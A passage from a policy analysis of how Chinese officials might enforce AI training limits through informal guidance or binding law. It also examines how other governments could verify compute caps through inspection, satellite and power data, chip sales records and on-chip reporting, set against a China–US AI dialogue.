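The model in the first section leaves this out because it assumes that officials use the lever whenever they notice a violation. If *r* is the chance that they do, the expected cost of open refusal is *prL*. Suppose compliance costs a developer 1 billion yuan, the lever would cost it 10 billion, and officials are 90% likely to notice a violation. If they would then use the lever half the time, refusal costs 4.5 billion on average and the developer complies. If they would use it one time in ten, refusal costs 0.9 billion on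 average and the developer refuses. At the border, *r* was close to one because customs held the chips by default and nobody had to decide to hurt Alibaba.

However, the Chinese government has repeatedly imposed heavy costs on companies it otherwise favoured when its leaders saw a political or security reason. It took Didi's app out of the stores days after the company's listing, and it undid the sale of Manus. If the leadership came to see loss of control over AI as an equally serious threat, *r* would rise quickly, and developers would know it.

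Some official documents suggest the state is concerned about AI safety. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The commerce ministry justified its draft export list partly as a way to keep AI under human control. The list would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code.

The same draft shows how much officials weigh the burden on industry. The ministry consulted the main companies before publishing it, described its scope as "precise and limited", and promised to remove technologies as they become outdated. Trivium China's podcast on the earlier talks with developers lists model competitiveness and security risk among the priorities Beijing was trying to balance. The draft does not restrict what developers may train domestically.

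Chip guidance probably shows fairly well how officials would manage reports, registers and tests tied to imports. These controls cost companies little, and they give the ministries information they would want for industrial planning anyway. Chip guidance is a poor basis for predicting how officials would handle a cap or a pause, because they would lose what they have been trying to promote and could not rely on customs officers to enforce it.

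Officials can also reverse an instruction overnight, as they did with the Nvidia chips. A developer told to pause would therefore keep its staff, data and code ready to resume, and might use the time to prepare a larger training run.

### Reassuring other governments

A government that slows its own developers wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. An unpublished instruction can't give it that assurance, even if every company obeys. American officials can't check what a Chinese regulator said on the phone, and since the US framework for testing models is also secret, Chinese officials are in much the same position.

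*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that binding domestic rules would make China's appeals for cooperation more credible. It treats California's SB 53 as the minimum for such rules. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death. Foreigners can compare a published law with what companies do, though the law alone doesn't prove that companies obey it.

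Others would rely on inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and how to verify them. Four of them would have governments ban outright any training run above a set size, and their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The last column below uses the same assumptions as the worked example.

| Banned above | Proposals | H200s that could reach the limit in 290 days |
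|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 100,000 |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of finding it. A hundred chips fit into 13 ordinary AI servers, which a university could keep in a basement. Informal guidance could plausibly support a limit at the 100,000-chip scale, because officials know who owns the few sites that large. A limit at the 100-chip scale would need a law that covered every owner of a small cluster, with penalties and inspectors.

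The draft treaty that proposes the 10^24 limit accepts this burden. It would also have governments monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week, and give an international body's staff restricted access to the training data. The limit is based on how much compute appears safe, judging by the performance of existing systems. It is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

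Guidance could help such an agreement at the start, because a government could tell its companies to declare their clusters and admit inspectors long before its legislature ratified anything. But it could also tell them by phone to hide a cluster, and outsiders would see neither instruction. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that doesn't pass through the host government, such as satellite images, power consumption and chipmakers' sales records. Nvidia's records would help with foreign chips but don't cover Chinese ones, which make up a growing share of China's compute.

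Chips could in principle report on their own use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that this would amount to a government-mandated security vulnerability in all advanced AI hardware and could drive AI use into an underground market. Beijing would probably object more strongly. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in 2025 on suspicion that the H20 could track or disable itself, so an American chip that openly did so would have little chance in Chinese data centres. An agreement might have to use monitoring devices that both sides had designed or inspected.

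AI Safety in China dates the launch of a China–US dialogue on AI to May 2026, and China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start discussions on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in October that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. The draft export list is more useful for those talks than any phone call to a developer, because American negotiators can read its figure of 10^26 FLOP and ask why it applies only to models that leave the country.
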